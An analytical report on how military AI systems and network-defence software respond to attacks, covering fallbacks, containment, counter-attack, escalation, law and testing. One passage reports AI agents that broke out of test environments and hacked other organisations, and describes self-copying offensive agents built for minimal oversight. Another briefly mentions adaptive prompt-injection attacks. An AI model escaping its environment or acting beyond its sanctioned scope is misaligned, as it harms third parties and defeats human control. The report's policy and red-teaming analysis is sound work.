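**Authenticated commands** use secret keys to prove that they came from the real operator. Authentication stops an enemy from ordering the drone home, or from unlocking its munition after a real alarm. It does not protect against jamming, which sends no command, so the table shows no change. Military satellite signals have similar protection, but Noh and colleagues note that the civilian signals consumer drones use have none.

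Hallyburton and Pajic want to extend the idea to sensors, which would have to prove they are running approved software. They warn that this can add delay and new points of failure. An ordinary digital signature would also not reveal malware inserted before the manufacturer signed the software.

If the operator's signing key expires or gets lost, the drone will ignore the operator's commands. And if the drone treats every message with a bad signature as an attack, an enemy can force a fallback just by sending junk. The drone should discard such messages, log them, and carry on.

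## What harm can automatic responses cause by themselves?

An automatic response can do harm without an enemy deliberately provoking it. Even if the monitor correctly detects an attack and the software works as designed, the response can cut a unit off from its network during a battle. The harm can be greater between states, because one side's automated defensive step may look to the other side like the start of an attack.

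### Cutting off a unit that needs the network

When software detects an intruder on a military network, it can isolate the affected machine, revoke an account's access, block traffic or suspend an AI agent. These steps contain the intruder, but they also stop any legitimate work that depends on the same machine or account.

Suppose malware on an artillery unit's computer is sending files to the enemy. The monitor detects it correctly, and the software isolates the computer within a second. This stops the theft, but it also stops the unit from receiving requests for support that infantry under fire send to that computer.

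The earlier rule for acting on an alarm doesn't fit this case, because it counts the cost of a response only when the alarm is false. An isolated computer is out of use either way. Let O be the cost of the outage, D the damage that isolation would prevent in a real attack, and p the probability that the attack is real. Isolation is worthwhile when

p × D > O, or p > O / D.

With invented values, the threshold changes a great deal with the unit's situation:

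| Computer | D | O | Isolate when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Artillery computer, unit in barracks | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Artillery computer, infantry under fire | 50 | 200 | Never |

In the last row, even certainty about the attack doesn't justify isolation. A better monitor wouldn't help.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that an agent might change a network setting and cut communications for an infantryman in contact with the enemy, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He called this an unacceptable risk and suggested using digital twins, simulated copies of the network, to forecast such effects.

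The software rarely has enough information to judge how much harm disconnecting a machine would do. An inventory can list a machine as an artillery computer, but not whether anyone is relying on it at that minute. Commanders could name machines that the software must leave connected during an operation, but an intruder who learned of the list could hide on one of them without being disconnected. A narrower response is often better. If the software blocks only the connection that carries stolen files, requests for support still get through.

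Other responses also have side effects. Revoking a shared account stops every program that uses it. Suspending an AI agent while it is changing a firewall's rules can leave the old openings closed and the new ones not yet made.

Defence researchers have designed simulations that penalise disruption. In CAGE Challenge 4, a 2024 competition for software that defends a simulated military network, the software lost points when ordinary users couldn't work, and the penalties changed with the phase of the mission.

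### What can autonomous network defence do so far?

DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge was an early test of fully automatic defence. Seven systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own with no human help. A system that replaced a program lost that service for the next round, and it lost further points if the new version ran slowly or broke a function. Patching every suspected flaw at once could therefore lose a system more points than leaving some of them alone.

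The machines have improved a great deal since then. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts that in the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, again with no human help, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 unknown flaws in real open-source software and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. The contest tested code repair, though, so it doesn't show how often automatic defence interrupts a working network.

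The US Army wants to go further with Project Griffin, which seeks a system called IRON that would automatically isolate machines or block traffic once suspicious activity crosses set thresholds. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the request to industry. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, administrators must be able to adjust the thresholds, stop pending actions with a "master kill switch" and reverse completed ones with an "undo" function. The Army also fears that an enemy could attack the AI agents.

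These are requirements for a product, so they don't show how well it works. The undo function can reconnect the artillery computer, but it can't make up for a request for support that went unanswered ten minutes earlier. The undo command also can't reach the machine if the original response cut the only path to it.

In August 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that people remained responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agent take risks on its own, DefenseScoop reported. This caution may ease in a war. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that after an exercise with technology companies in April, Army officials asked whether agents should have more freedom during a conflict, and Eubank's staff began work on a scale of acceptable risk.

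Agents could be given more freedom in wartime because attacks may arrive faster than people can respond. But outages also do the most harm in wartime, so both D and O rise, and the threshold could move either way. During a war, an army could reasonably let agents act freely on its payroll system while restricting them on the network that carries requests for artillery fire.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a workable rule for peacetime. An accountable person approves a set of reversible actions in advance, and the software may then take them at machine speed. It may isolate a working machine by itself only if there is a tested way to restore the machine automatically. Otherwise a person must approve each case. Its author, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, writes that extending the framework to physical systems would need separate treatment, because people often can't undo what such systems do.

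### One faulty update on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches computers for attacks. The update contained a detection rule with 21 fields, but the program that received it provided only 20 values. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already disabled 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

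A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, with no attacker involved. The outage did so much damage because large organisations had installed the same defensive software throughout their networks. Withdrawing the update didn't repair machines that had already crashed. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file, and it was six days before CrowdStrike reported 97% of its Windows sensors back online.

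Falcon crashed the machines by accident, but a security program can also disable machines when it works as designed and acts on wrong information. In April 2010, an update from McAfee caused its antivirus software to identify an essential Windows file as a virus. The software quarantined the file, as it was designed to do with a real virus, and many computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. A faulty rule in a system like IRON could isolate every machine that runs a particular legitimate program.

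Releasing updates in stages limits the damage a faulty one can do. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of customers' machines first and waited an hour, the same fault would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for such updates. Staging also delays protection for the other 99% of machines by an hour, which matters when attackers are already using a new flaw.

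Engineers could limit how many machines the software isolates without asking a person, for example to 5% of a unit's machines in ten minutes. This would limit the damage from a mistaken rule, but a fast-spreading worm could infect the rest of the unit while the software waited for approval. Engineers could set a higher limit for office machines than for those that guide weapons.

### Containment and counter-attack

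All of these measures act on the defender's own network, whereas an automatic counter-attack would damage or disable the computer from which the attack seems to come. Unlike a counter-attack, containment doesn't require the defender to know who the attacker is. The artillery unit's software only has to detect that its own machine is infected.

An automatic counter-attack could hit the wrong target, because it would have only seconds to identify the attacker. Attackers usually work through other people's computers, so the machine at the other end of a connection often belongs to another victim. They also leave false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a fingerprint that matched North Korean malware, but the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged the match. US prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence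 officers over that attack and others in October 2020, more than two and a half years later.

The effect on the odds is large. Suppose two alarms have raised the probability of a real attack to 90%, and the software identifies the right attacker 70% of the time. The chance that a counter-attack hits a guilty party is

0.9 × 0.7 = 63%.

A counter-attack has benefit B if it hits the right target and does harm H if it hits the wrong one. It is worthwhile only when the chance of hitting the right target exceeds H / (B + H). If B is 20 and H is 180, because the wrong target might be a hospital in a neutral country, the threshold is 90%. Even with a perfect monitor, the chance of hitting the right target would be only 70%.

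Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told James Bamford in a 2014 interview for Wired that the National Security Agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. He warned that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, leading the United States to attack a Russian hospital. The claim that MonsterMind could retaliate rests on his account.

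There is better evidence that the US Army is building agents able to attack on their own. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes Army Cyber Command documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would find their own way through networks and "neutralize" targets, for example by disabling them or deleting something from them. A question-and-answer document for contractors says the programme is mainly for offensive missions.

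According to public records described in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Army received 65 papers from companies and chose one bid in October 2026, with a prototype due around 23 November. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In one example from the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds the other devices on its network and makes copies of itself for three of them.

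People who send an agent to work without oversight on an air-gapped network may be unable to call it back, as with a jammed drone. The agent can also copy itself, which a drone can't. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger holds a strong position on AI development, but recent events give this warning some weight. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, which nobody had intended.

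Having such an agent removes a technical obstacle to automatic retaliation. Once an army has both a monitor that detects attacks and an agent that can carry one out, connecting the two takes little engineering, and the main barrier is a decision not to connect them. Having the agent doesn't mean that an alarm will launch it, however, and ECHOTRIBBLE is not evidence of a plan for automatic retaliation.

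### Danks's argument about instability

David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that attacks on AI can make military encounters less stable even if no AI decides to use force. He says people find it hard to predict when an attack on AI will work, because the conditions make no sense to humans. They also find it hard to predict how the system will then behave. An army may therefore be surprised by both the attack and its own equipment.

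Danks worries most about intelligence work, where there is too much data for people to check. An enemy can influence a commander's decision to use force by distorting the intelligence it is based on. Danks's extreme case is nuclear weapons. Even if only a human can order their use, AI may process the warning data that the human relies on.

Armies have always deceived one another, but Danks says no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle. AI therefore adds a kind of error that officers have no experience detecting. Requiring the AI to explain itself might help, but he argues that this could limit its performance and that people may not have time to read the explanation.

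The argument is plausible, but Danks offers no case in which an attack on AI caused a crisis. The argument also partly supports automated responses, since a system that detects the distortion and warns the commander reduces the danger. But the response can itself cause trouble if the other side sees and misreads it.

### How could two automatic systems provoke each other?

Automatic defensive responses could leave two rival warships ready to fire on each other within seconds, even if neither had attacked the other. Suppose the ships are a few kilometres apart and the first detects satellite spoofing. Its software attributes the spoofing to the second ship, puts the defensive gun in automatic mode and switches on the radar that aims it. The second ship detects the radar, which usually means that someone is preparing to fire, and its software does the same. The spoofing may have come from a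 third country, or from a transmitter ashore that was protecting something else.

Simple arithmetic shows how such an exchange can grow. Let r be the strength of each response relative to the attack that a side believes it has suffered, and m the factor by which it overestimates that attack. After n responses, the exchange has changed in strength by a factor of

(r × m)ⁿ.

Suppose each side tries to match the other's last move, so r = 1, but overestimates that move by 30%. After ten responses, the exchange is 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as strong. If each response takes 30 seconds, this happens in five minutes, and both sides' logs would record only proportionate responses. If both sides instead set r to 0.7, each response is 0.91 times as strong as the one before, and after ten responses the exchange has fallen to about 39% of its original strength. Real forces run out of weapons, and people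 intervene, so the growth wouldn't continue for long. But a designer who wants proportionate responses should still set r below 1 to allow for overestimates.

The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Danks mentions briefly. American share prices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and then mostly recovered. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one investor used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them with one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

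The trouble in the 2010 flash crash came from how trading programs reacted to one another, not from a fault in any one of them, which makes the case useful for thinking about weapons. The crash also had a deliberate element. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake orders they said had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing.

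The comparison is imperfect because the crash was easier to stop and reverse than a military crisis would be. The exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Officials later cancelled the most absurd trades. In a military crisis, no equivalent of the exchange can stop both sides, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Financial programs also interact millions of times a day, so their owners learn how they affect one another, whereas the automatic systems of two rival states may interact for the first time in a crisis.

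### A game with thinking machines

RAND, an American research institute, studied this problem with a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game simulated a conventional crisis in a future East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

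The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This makes it harder to use reduced autonomy as a purely technical response to an attack, because a state that restores its weapons' autonomy after a false alarm may seem to be making a threat. The enemy may also fail to notice a reduction, since it can't see a software setting.

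Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A classifier may label a ship that slows down to show restraint as one preparing to fire.

The evidence is weak because it comes from one game, which RAND presents as exploratory, and people had to imagine how the future machines would behave. Another group of players might have avoided the escalation or made it worse. The game shows one way a crisis could go wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

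*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a workshop in which experts ranked possible responses to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, which includes jamming, to physical strikes and cyber operations. Jamming, which seems mild because it destroys nothing, could cause more deaths than the participants expected if the attacking drones respond to it by choosing their own targets.

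### False warnings and lost warnings

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to advise his superiors. Relations between the two countries were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

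Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he had a "funny feeling" in his gut. He also doubted the alert because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

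Petrov's case, which people often cite as proof that a human must stay involved, does show what a sceptical person can add. But his judgement depended on a second type of sensor and a sense of what a plausible attack looks like, and an automatic system could also have used both. He couldn't have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might have stopped the process if he had passed the warning on. He also wasn't facing an enemy trying to deceive him, who would probably have shown him a more believable number of missiles.

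The opposite failure is a warning system that suddenly stops working. Suppose a state relies on AI to find missile launches in its satellite data, and software shuts the AI down after a monitor detects tampering. Shutting down a compromised model is sound because it keeps the model from misleading anyone, but the state's leaders now can't see whether an attack is coming. An enemy planning a first strike would want to blind them just before it.

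Suppose the leaders put the chance of an imminent attack at 1 in 1,000, and think such a shutdown is 50 times as likely before an attack as at other times. Seeing the shutdown would then raise the odds from 1 to 999 to 50 to 999, a probability of about 4.8%. That could be enough for them to raise the alert level, disperse missiles or, if they fear losing their weapons, consider using those weapons first. The other side would see those preparations and might react too.

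If the warning system often shuts down for harmless reasons, and the leaders know it, a shutdown might be only five times as likely before an attack as at other times. The probability that a shutdown signals an attack then stays at about 0.5%. But an enemy could exploit the leaders' familiarity with harmless shutdowns.

Kunertova points out that as AI systems become more complex, foreign interference becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary failure. She recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems and rehearse backup ways of passing on information. For warning systems, a fallback should therefore already be running when the automatic response is triggered. Older software could process the same satellite data in parallel, and radar could provide separate data. The suspect AI could also keep reporting, with its output marked as unverified, so that leaders know to trust it less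 but still have warning information.

### Can automatic restraint slow a crisis?

Some automatic responses restrain a system instead of adding speed or force. The patrol drone that locks its munition when it detects spoofing makes a mistaken strike less likely, and it reacts faster than any person could. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that monitor for civilians and pause an engagement when they detect a risk. The best-documented example of such a pause comes from finance, where trading stopped for five seconds during the flash crash.

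Restraint can also give people time. If both warships had automatically held fire and kept their aiming radars off for two minutes, their captains could have talked by radio. In the arithmetic above, a hold sets r to zero on one side, which ends the exchange unless either side starts a new one.

This reply to the fear of escalation is strong for surveillance drones and other systems that can safely wait. It is weaker for a ship under missile attack, where a two-minute hold could be fatal. It also depends on how the enemy reacts. An enemy who knows that the software holds fire may attack during the pause, and one who can't tell that it is holding fire has no reason to do the same.

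The Belfer Center supports some automatic restraint, but it also warns that relying too heavily on AI in decisions could cause unintended engagements and leave less time for diplomacy. These views are compatible because a state can let software stop an engagement automatically while requiring a person to start one. Kunertova's recommendations partly conflict with this warning, because she wants NATO to delegate authority in advance for when time is very short, so that commanders aren't paralysed. If that authority covers strikes as well as defensive measures, it will need a narrow definition of the attack that triggers it.

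### The US and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for incidents involving AI. The White House announced the agreement after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed it from the Chinese side. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

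Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. For automated responses, a useful agreement might cover an agent that has spread beyond its intended network, or a weapon that fired after a false alarm. It might also cover a warning system that has shut itself down, although a state would be reluctant to tell a rival that it might miss an attack.

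A call can't interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, but it can help afterwards, when leaders are deciding whether the first strike was deliberate. If an American counter-attack hit a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake, a prompt admission could persuade Beijing not to retaliate. Chinese officials would have to believe it, though, and a state might also blame a software malfunction after a deliberate attack. Sharing logs of the alarm and the response would make the claim more credible but could reveal how the system works and where it is weak.

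A call to the other side can help only if they answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined.

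## What do the rules require, and how can a response be tested?

No treaty specifies how an AI-enabled weapon should respond when it detects an attack on its AI. States choose their own fallbacks and judge for themselves whether those are good enough. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules, which require tests against an enemy who adapts. Such tests are hard to design because the usual statistical methods assume that the trials are a random sample of what the weapon will meet in war.

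### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack (a "human in the loop"). An autonomous weapon can meet the standard if people decide carefully when and where to launch it.

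The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Designers must match the weapon's safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. A missile battery should therefore have stronger protection than the patrol drone, which carries one small munition.

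Operators must have clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, add the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither provision specifies whether software or a person should switch things off. A drone could comply by locking its own munition or by waiting for its operator to lock it, although jamming would block the operator's command.

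The directive requires the display to make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. With such a display, the Patriot crew of April 2003 might have known that launchers returned to "ready" would fire automatically. The display must also give "transparent feedback on system status", so an operator should be able to see that a drone has entered a fallback. The directive doesn't expressly require the drone to report what triggered the fallback.

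Testing must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". After the first operational tests, testers must identify any new operating states that a software change creates. The Pentagon's testing office then directs additional tests of each new state, and a change to the permitted switches between states may require a new test of the whole system. A fallback is an operating state in this sense, so the rules on operating states matter most for automated responses, though they don't mention fallbacks by name.

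The directive covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. The patrol drone falls under it because of the munition. Software that isolates computers on a military network does not, and a language model that summarises reports for a headquarters probably doesn't either. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

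The directive is an internal order that binds the department, but the department can change it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review that most autonomous weapons require. Legislative text reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets out a duty to give notice of such waivers, but this would not prevent them. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials told a congressional watchdog that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's wider guidance on AI.

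### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The presidential order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one without publicising it, so the 2023 version is the latest public text but may no longer be in force.

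The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about speed. It requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to change their purchasing so they can quickly bring in models from several suppliers. This makes sense after the slow replacement of Claude, and having several suppliers could give a headquarters a spare model to switch to, but every added model brings more modes that somebody has to test.

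The order also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Either an automated response or an operator with an off switch would provide this. The order defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and recovering from adversarial attacks, but none of its public instructions uses the term, although a classified annex might.

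One instruction requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. No agency can fully meet this requirement. Contracts with suppliers don't stop an enemy from using a jammer, and an enemy who can force a drone to fly home can already degrade it.

The order may yet help with testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it asks for plans for an AI test range. However, the order, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. If a fallback fails, the organisation that approved it will therefore also judge the failure.

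### How do the international texts compare?

NATO's principles and the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI come closer to addressing automatic fallbacks than the UN talks have, but neither is legally binding. The United States initiated the declaration, and more than 50 states endorsed it.

| Text | Legal force | Nearest provision to an automatic fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the US Department of Defense | A weapon that can't stay within its operator's limits must end the engagement or get further input |
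| US presidential order (June 2026) | Binds US agencies, but nobody can enforce it in court | AI must allow monitoring and corrective action |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment by the allies | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | Safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate such a system |
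| UN decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Continues talks and sets no rules for weapons | None |

The NATO and Political Declaration provisions closely resemble the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, so their agreement is weak evidence that many states reached the same view independently. All three also refer to unintended behaviour rather than attacks. A spoofed drone may show no unintended behaviour until it is too late to deactivate it.

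The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed formal negotiations on rules: Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

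Countries at UN talks on AI weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions at the talks require consensus, so one country can block them. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it less favorably.

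States have already agreed to a binding rule for an automatic fail-safe under the same convention. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A rule for drones would be harder to write, because the fail-safe would have to detect an attack that an enemy is trying to hide, while a mine's needs only a timer. States could still agree on simpler requirements, such as a munition lock that engages after a set time without contact.

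### Does each fallback mode need its own legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Neither the protocol nor the directive mentions fallback modes.

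How much review a mode needs should depend on what it lets the weapon do. If the patrol drone's fallback is to lock its munition and circle, the lawyers have little to examine. But if the fallback lets a jammed drone choose its own targets, they have to ask whether it can tell a military truck from a bus without human supervision, and approval of the normal mode doesn't establish that it can. The need for review is less obvious when the fallback is a second classifier, because the munition and the rules stay the same. But the new classifier makes different mistakes, so the reviewers need to know how often it mislabels civilian vehicles.

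One review can probably cover every mode if it examines each one, but not modes that engineers add later. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for a new review when a modification changes a weapon's function. A fallback that chooses targets can also bring the whole weapon under the American senior review, and field commanders may not add such a fallback without approval from that review.

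Models that change in the field are harder to review. A drone carrying the computer board that Song and colleagues tested could make new classifiers far faster than any lawyer could review them. The directive requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon when its algorithms "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Retrained copies of one network are meant to respond differently to the same image, though a designer could still argue that they don't substantially differ. A workable compromise would be to review the process that makes the models and automatically test each copy against a fixed error limit before the drone may use it.

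### Who is responsible when an enemy's deception causes the harm?

The law of war generally permits deception, including camouflage, decoys and false information. It also gives duties to whoever conducts an attack, such as taking feasible precautions to spare civilians. If an enemy fools a weapon's AI and the weapon then kills civilians, it isn't obvious which side had those duties.

Jonathan Kwik, a scholar of military AI and the law of war, proposed a test in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024). Under this test, the legal responsibilities of an attacker should pass to the people who use a countermeasure against AI when they can foresee that it will cause harm.

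Under the test, an enemy who paints a truck so that the patrol drone's classifier overlooks it takes on none of the attacker's responsibilities, because the enemy can foresee only that the drone will miss the truck. But an enemy who uses false signals to divert a munition from an ammunition depot to the market next door does take on those responsibilities, because the enemy can foresee the deaths.

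Suppose the enemy jams a drone's radio, and the drone responds by choosing its own target and hits a bus. Whether the enemy could foresee this depends on what it knows about the fallback. The drone's owners could foresee the danger, but the enemy probably couldn't unless they had published the fallback. Uncomfortably, this means a state could shift some of the blame to the enemy by announcing a dangerous fallback.

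Both sides can share responsibility. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations to civilians. A commander who sends a drone into an area where jamming is common can foresee the drone's fallback at least as well as the enemy can, and could have chosen one that holds fire.

Kwik's test is a scholar's proposal, not settled law. To apply it, investigators would also have to establish that an attack occurred, what it triggered and what each side knew. An attack can look like an ordinary fault, as it did when Hallyburton and Pajic made a military vehicle stop by attacking its lidar. Detailed logs of each trigger and response would therefore help to assign responsibility and repair the system.

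### How many trials would twelve modes need?

Suppose the patrol drone can run any of three classifiers at any of four autonomy levels. That gives 3 × 4 = 12 modes. Each mode can change directly to any of the 11 others, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 possible transitions. Tests need to cover transitions as well as modes, because the change itself can go wrong. For instance, a new classifier might start while a permission granted under the old one is still active.

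Let p be the probability that a transition fails, and n the number of independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers can set this to 5% and solve for p, which gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

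Testing all 132 transitions this way takes 132 × 300 = 39,600 trials. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 275 days of continuous testing. Even then, each transition could fail 1% of the time, and a drone that changed mode ten times per patrol would have a failure on nearly one patrol in ten at that rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, the figure in the mine protocol, would take about 3,000 trials per transition, or nearly 400,000 in all.

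The 95% confidence also applies to each transition separately. If all 132 transitions failed 1% of the time, six or seven would probably pass all 300 trials. To be 95% confident about all of them together, testers would need about 784 failure-free trials of each, or more than 103,000 in total.

It is cheaper to permit fewer transitions:

| Rule for changing modes | Transitions | Trials at 300 each |
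|---|---|---|
| Any mode to any other | 132 | 39,600 |
| Change the model or the autonomy level, never both at once | 60 | 18,000 |
| Every change passes through one locked mode | 22 | 6,600 |

Under the last rule, the patrol drone would lock its munition, make the change and only then regain its permissions. This takes the drone a few seconds, but a ship's defensive gun might not have that long during a missile attack. The rule also works only if the locked mode clears everything left over from the previous mode. If an old target or permission survives the change, the drone's behaviour also depends on its earlier modes, so testers have to check sequences of changes.

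Directive 3000.09 calls for modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" when testers check changed software. A simulator can run 39,600 trials quickly and repeat a failure exactly. However, it can only reveal failures that its programmers made it able to simulate, so testers need real flights to check whether the simulator behaves like the drone. For the simplest fallbacks, engineers can replace many trials with a proof, as in runtime assurance, if the sensors meet the proof's assumptions.

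### Why does an adaptive enemy break the statistics?

The calculation assumes that the trial conditions are a random sample of the conditions in use. That is reasonable for wind or engine faults, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which the drone fails and creates them.

A series of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on how often switching models or reducing autonomy would fail under the mix of conditions used in the tests. The transition could still fail under some conditions, and an enemy needs only one of these that it can bring about.

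Suppose a drone unlocks its munition by mistake if its radio link fails at one particular moment during a change of classifier. In ordinary flight, the link fails at that moment in one of every 1,000 changes. The chance that 300 random trials all miss the flaw is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If the enemy learns of the flaw and can time its jamming, the failure rate may rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%, even though the drone hasn't changed and the test report was correct.

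Repeated attempts cause trouble even without such a flaw. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an enemy with 64 attempts has a

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

chance of succeeding at least once. An enemy who learns from each failure can do better still, much as the prompt injections in Chen and colleagues' tests succeeded far more often when the attacker revised them between attempts.

Random trials can find ordinary faults, but they need to be combined with red-teaming, in which people play the enemy and try to make the system fail. A red team testing an automated response should try to stop it from starting, trigger it when it would do harm, and make the system restore its permissions too early.

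If a red team fails to unlock the munition, the report should record what the team knew, what equipment it had and how long it tried. Failing after two weeks with full access to the design is much better evidence of security than failing after two days without access. Neither result gives a failure rate, or a 95% confidence limit on what a real enemy could do, because nobody can draw a random sample of future enemies. When engineers fix what the team found, a different team should test the new version, because the fixes may only work against the first team's methods.

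### What have military red teams found?

The clearest published findings concern the security of weapons in general. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found critical cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control. In another test, the intrusion detector correctly flagged the testers, but its warning light was always red, so this didn't alert the operators, a failure that testing the detector alone would have missed.

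Results for military AI are harder to find. In January 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office reported on a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for problems in language models meant for military medicine. They produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. The trial examined the models' answers, so it provides little information about how software should respond to an attack.

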